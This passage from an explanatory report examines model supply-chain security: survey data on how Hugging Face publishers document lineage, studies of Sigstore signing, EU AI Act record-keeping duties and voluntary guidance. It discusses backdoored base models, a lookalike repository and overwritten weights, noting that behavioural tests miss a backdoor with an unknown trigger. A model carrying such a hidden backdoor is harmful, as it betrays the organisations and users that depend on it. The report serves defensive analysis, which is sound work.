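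Producers and consumers also disagree about where to put information, and their answers differed significantly for 16 of the 20 kinds studied. For example, 67.5 per cent of producers put the training configuration in the README file, while 42.0 per cent of consumers look for it in a configuration file. Some of the disagreement may come from the wording, because the researchers counted the README and the model card as separate places, but on Hugging Face they are the same file. Many of the 65.0 per cent of producers who put evaluation results in the README may therefore mean the same place as the 37.7 per cent of consumers who expect them in the model card.

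Among producers, 27.9 per cent trace a model's lineage beyond its immediate parent, as do 31.4 per cent of consumers. These percentages fit 12 of 43 producers and 22 of 70 consumers, so some people probably skipped the question. Ajibode and colleagues attribute the low rates to missing information rather than lack of interest. The most common complaint among producers was that the information is scattered across Hugging Face, GitHub and papers, while among consumers it was that creators had not documented the base model. Missing information is surely part of the explanation, but only 6.3 per cent of consumers put undocumented upstream models among their three main worries, so lack of interest may play a part too.

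Most respondents who check a base model rely on what other people have written about it:

| How they check the base model | Producers | Consumers |
|---|---|---|
| Tags, model cards and other platform metadata | 60.0% | 40.0% |
| Academic publications | 56.0% | 34.7% |
| The organisation's reputation | 48.0% | 24.2% |
| Manual audit or inspection of the weights | 24.0% | 14.7% |

The fake Privacy Filter could have passed the first two checks, since its card was a copy and linked to OpenAI's own PDF. The last row is hard to interpret because inspecting weights reveals little without special tools, and the respondents did not have to explain what their inspection involved. Ajibode and colleagues report no figure for comparing digests or verifying signatures, which would take less effort than an audit and test something more specific.

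The researchers also asked what people do when a parent model turns out to have a bias or a security flaw. Both groups mostly test their own model's behavior rather than systematically working out which of their models depend on the faulty one. One producer's answer was to "run targeted evaluations on my model". This is sensible for a bias, which shows up in ordinary use, but it works poorly for a backdoor with an unknown trigger, because the model will pass the tests.

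Testing behaviour matches consumers' concerns. When asked for their three main concerns, 42.1 per cent of consumers chose performance below the publisher's claims, and 18.9 per cent chose security vulnerabilities in the weights or code.

### How far to trust 145 answers

Ajibode and colleagues invited 697 producers and 1,838 consumers, and about 7 per cent of the producers and 5 per cent of the consumers replied. They could invite only people with a public email address, and 5,981 of the 90,351 contributors on the producers' side had one. They first invited a random sample, then people who had been active in the previous six months. Two-thirds of the consumers who replied came from the second group.

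Even with a perfectly random sample of 50, the true share of producers who fully document most of their models could be anywhere from about 12 to 35 per cent. The gap between producers and consumers in manual inspection, 24.0 against 14.7 per cent, could arise by chance about one time in six.

The low response rate is a bigger problem, because no formula corrects for it. People willing to spend 15 to 20 minutes on questions about documentation probably care about it more than those who ignored the email, in which case real practice is worse than the survey suggests. People who had a bad experience may also have been more likely to respond, which would push some of the results the other way. The answers are good evidence that reliance on metadata is common and that deeper checks are less common. They cannot establish what percentage of Hugging Face publishers follow any given practice, and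 they do not cover private registries or companies that do not release their models.

### Signing in practice

In September 2024, 12 practitioners from nine companies met to discuss the security of software supply chains. *S3C2 Summit 2024-09* (Rahman, Acar and colleagues, 2025) reports that one of them saw verifying that a downloaded model came from its claimed author and had not been tampered with as an open problem. Participants also left open which of a model's files to hash. The OMS signing format resolved that question in 2025 by listing every file in a manifest, so the remaining difficulty is getting people to use it.

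Researchers have studied how people use signing mainly in ordinary software. *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (Kalu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 17 experienced practitioners about Sigstore, which replaces long-lived keys with a login. Thirteen worked for organisations that used it. Eight praised its ease of use, and others liked the short-lived keys, the link to existing accounts and how well it works with container tools.

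Five of the same people worried that the public log would reveal private information about their company's software. Three needed to verify signatures on networks cut off from the internet, where they could not reach the log. Four had run into limits on how many signatures the public service would issue, and six found the documentation lacking. Running a private service would solve some of these problems, but only two participants had managed to set one up. Four participants' organisations did not use Sigstore, mostly for organisational reasons such as a policy against relying on outside open-source projects.

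Hardly any participants mentioned monitoring the log, and without monitoring, a stolen login can go unnoticed. The first invitations went to people connected with in-toto, and the rest came through personal contacts. This made the group unusually expert, so less specialised teams probably monitor even less.

A second study suggests that logging in has moved the difficulty elsewhere. In *Identity-Based Signing Shifts, Not Solves, Usability*, Kalu, Tran and colleagues (2026) examined about 3,900 problem reports on GitHub for Sigstore and four similar systems, and classed 2,965 as usability problems. Command-line tools accounted for 19.4 per cent of the places where users got stuck, and policies and configuration for 14.8 per cent. In one case, verification failed with a general error message, and the user had to switch on debugging output to learn that the certificate named the wrong identity.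 An engineer at the insurer who saw only the general message could not tell whether an impostor had signed or someone had mistyped the identity.

In fitted trends, reports about Cosign, Sigstore's signing tool, fell by about 3.75 per cent a month, or roughly 84 per cent over the study's four years, while reports about a newer system, OpenPubKey, rose about sevenfold. The fall may mean that Sigstore has become easier to use, but fewer new users may be trying it, or they may be asking for help elsewhere. A language model sorted most of the reports and matched the human coders on the type of problem only 62.5 per cent of the time, so small differences between categories mean little.

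None of these studies measures how often organisations use a registry or an audit log to catch a tampered model. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 12 professionals about attacks on machine learning, does not measure this either. Five respondents had come across security vulnerabilities in machine-learning projects they had worked on, but the results do not show which records, if any, helped find them.

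### What the EU AI Act demands

The EU AI Act places most of its documentation and logging duties on providers and deployers. Providers develop an AI system, or have someone develop it, and release it or put it into service under their own name. Deployers use a system in their work. An insurer that builds a model for its own staff can be both.

The strictest duties in the EU AI Act apply to high-risk systems. These are systems with a use listed in Annex III, such as sorting job applications, or parts of products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I. The duties have not started. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law adopted on 8 July, postponed them and took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The record-keeping duty now begins on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and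 on 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*. The original dates were 16 and 12 months earlier, respectively.

| Article | Who is bound | What they must keep | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Providers of high-risk systems | Technical documentation, written before release and kept up to date | Usually the provider; an outside body for some systems; authorities on request |
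| 12 and 19 | Providers of high-risk systems | Automatic logs, for at least six months where the provider controls them | As for Article 11 |
| 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | The logs under their control, for at least six months | Authorities on request |
| 53 | Providers of general-purpose models | Technical documentation for authorities, and a version for companies that build on the model | The EU's AI Office on request |

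For most Annex III uses, the provider assesses its own compliance, so nobody outside the company has to read the documentation before release. An authority can ask for the documentation later, and the Act allows fines of up to €7.5 million or 1 per cent of worldwide turnover for a company that answers with false or misleading information.

The required documentation resembles a long model card. The European Commission's *Recital 71* lists a system's characteristics, capabilities and limitations, its algorithms and data, and how the provider trained it, tested it and manages its risks. Annex IV adds pre-trained components from other companies and cybersecurity measures. It does not require a digest of the model files, so the documentation would still correctly describe the model the provider built even if somebody overwrote the weights after release. Article 15 requires suitable measures against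 poisoned training data and tampered pre-trained components, but lets the provider choose them.

The logging duty is similarly open. Under Article 12, quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, follow the system after its release and monitor its operation. An attacker's new weights could well count as a substantial modification. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* connects this purpose with unique identifiers for datasets and training runs, but notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record. A provider could plausibly comply by logging inputs, outputs and errors without ever recording the digest of the loaded model.

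The six-month minimum for keeping logs may also be too short. In the insurer's case, the attacker replaced the base model's weights on 12 January and the warning came on 5 October. Six months of logs would have gone back only to early April, after the insurer had downloaded the base model, fine-tuned it and released version 7.

Version 7 might not fall under these articles at all. The insurance entry in Annex III covers systems that assess risk or set prices for individuals in life and health insurance. On a plain reading, a model that reads claims letters does neither, but the insurer's lawyers would have to decide. A model that priced health policies from the same letters would probably be covered.

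The duties on general-purpose models in Article 53 have applied since August 2025, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists a wider enforcement role for the AI Office among this summer's changes. The company behind the insurer's base model would normally have to describe the model to the AI Office on request, and to the companies that build on it. However, the Act exempts models under a free and open-source licence from both duties if their weights, architecture and usage information are public, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Many models on Hugging Face meet those conditions. The exemption spares volunteers work they could hardly manage, but it also removes these duties from many of the models whose origins are hardest to check.

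### What the voluntary guidance adds

The advice that deals most directly with tampering is voluntary and does not require an outside check. *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 2024, adapts NIST's general framework for secure software development to AI. It advises developers to publish hashes or signatures for their models, and to verify the integrity and provenance of any model they acquire before using it. Together, these steps would have protected the insurer against a lookalike repository, provided that it obtained the signer's identity from a reliable source.

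National cybersecurity agencies give similar advice. The Australian Signals Directorate's joint guidance covers registries of approved versions, and the G7 group's list of elements for an AIBOM includes the digest that the Act leaves out. Neither document requires anyone to produce these records or have someone else check them.

The insurer can make this advice binding on a paid supplier by writing it into their contract. The contract could require the supplier to sign every release, state the parent model's exact revision and report a compromise within a day. If a stranger uploaded the model for free, the insurer's only leverage is to choose a different model.

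### Whether to make templates compulsory

Consumers in the survey by Ajibode and colleagues most wanted a mandatory model card template. One said that Hugging Face already has a format and "enforcing it is a small step". The researchers agree that platforms should make cards mandatory. Since producers mostly blame gaps in documentation on a lack of time, a rule might help by getting them to put documentation ahead of work that can wait.

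Signing offers some evidence that rules have this effect. In interviews about Sigstore by Kalu and colleagues, two practitioners said their organisations had switched to Sigstore because security standards recommended it, and two others said regulation had played a part. One recalled that after the requirements were set, "it just sped up the process".

The experience with software bills of materials is less encouraging. At the 2024 summit, participants said that companies demand these lists from vendors mostly to comply with government rules. They had no clear way to use the lists, and some found it more informative to scan the software themselves. They also had to trust vendors about the contents, because checking meant taking the product apart, and nobody at the meeting had a sustainable way to do that. Rahman and colleagues report the same doubt about suppliers who grade their own build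 process against SLSA, since they can make up the grade. The summit was a conversation among 12 people two years ago, but they were describing an actual mandate rather than an imagined one, as the consumers were.

Making documentation mandatory also doesn't give producers more time to write it. A producer who must complete ten fields before uploading a model may well paste in anything that fills them. The AIBOMs that Erfan and colleagues generated show that a filled field can contain little useful information, although a program, rather than a hurried producer, wrote the placeholder text in them. Sixty per cent of producers and 34.7 per cent of consumers predicted resistance to mandatory use of SPDX's AI profile, one of the more demanding formats, and no consumer picked it as a beneficial measure. One producer compared tracking every data source and library to counting grains of sand on a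 beach.

A false entry can do more harm than a missing one. Suppose 100 models on a hub descend from a base model with a backdoor, and 40 of their model cards list it as the parent. The other 60 leave the field empty, so anyone searching for descendants knows to check those models. The hub then makes the field compulsory, and 30 of the 60 publishers name the right parent while 30 write "none" because it is quicker. A search now finds 70 models instead of 40, but the remaining 30 look as if somebody had cleared them. With these numbers, the rule is probably still worth having. If only five of the 60 publishers named the right parent, it would probably do more harm than good.

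The hub can improve those odds by accepting "unknown" as an answer, so that a hurried publisher can finish the form honestly. It can also fill in the fields that need no human knowledge by computing the digest of every file, recording which account uploaded it, and checking that the declared parent revision exists. For a sample of uploads, it could compare the weights with those of the declared parent, or with popular base models where the publisher wrote "none".

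Only the publisher knows a model's limits, its intended uses and the origin of its training data, and a hub cannot easily catch a false answer. The case for requiring this information is therefore weaker, except where an authority can demand the evidence and fine a company for misleading it. The Act's fines may make an established company more careful, but they are unlikely to deter an impostor with a throwaway account, who can fill in every required field by copying the genuine card.
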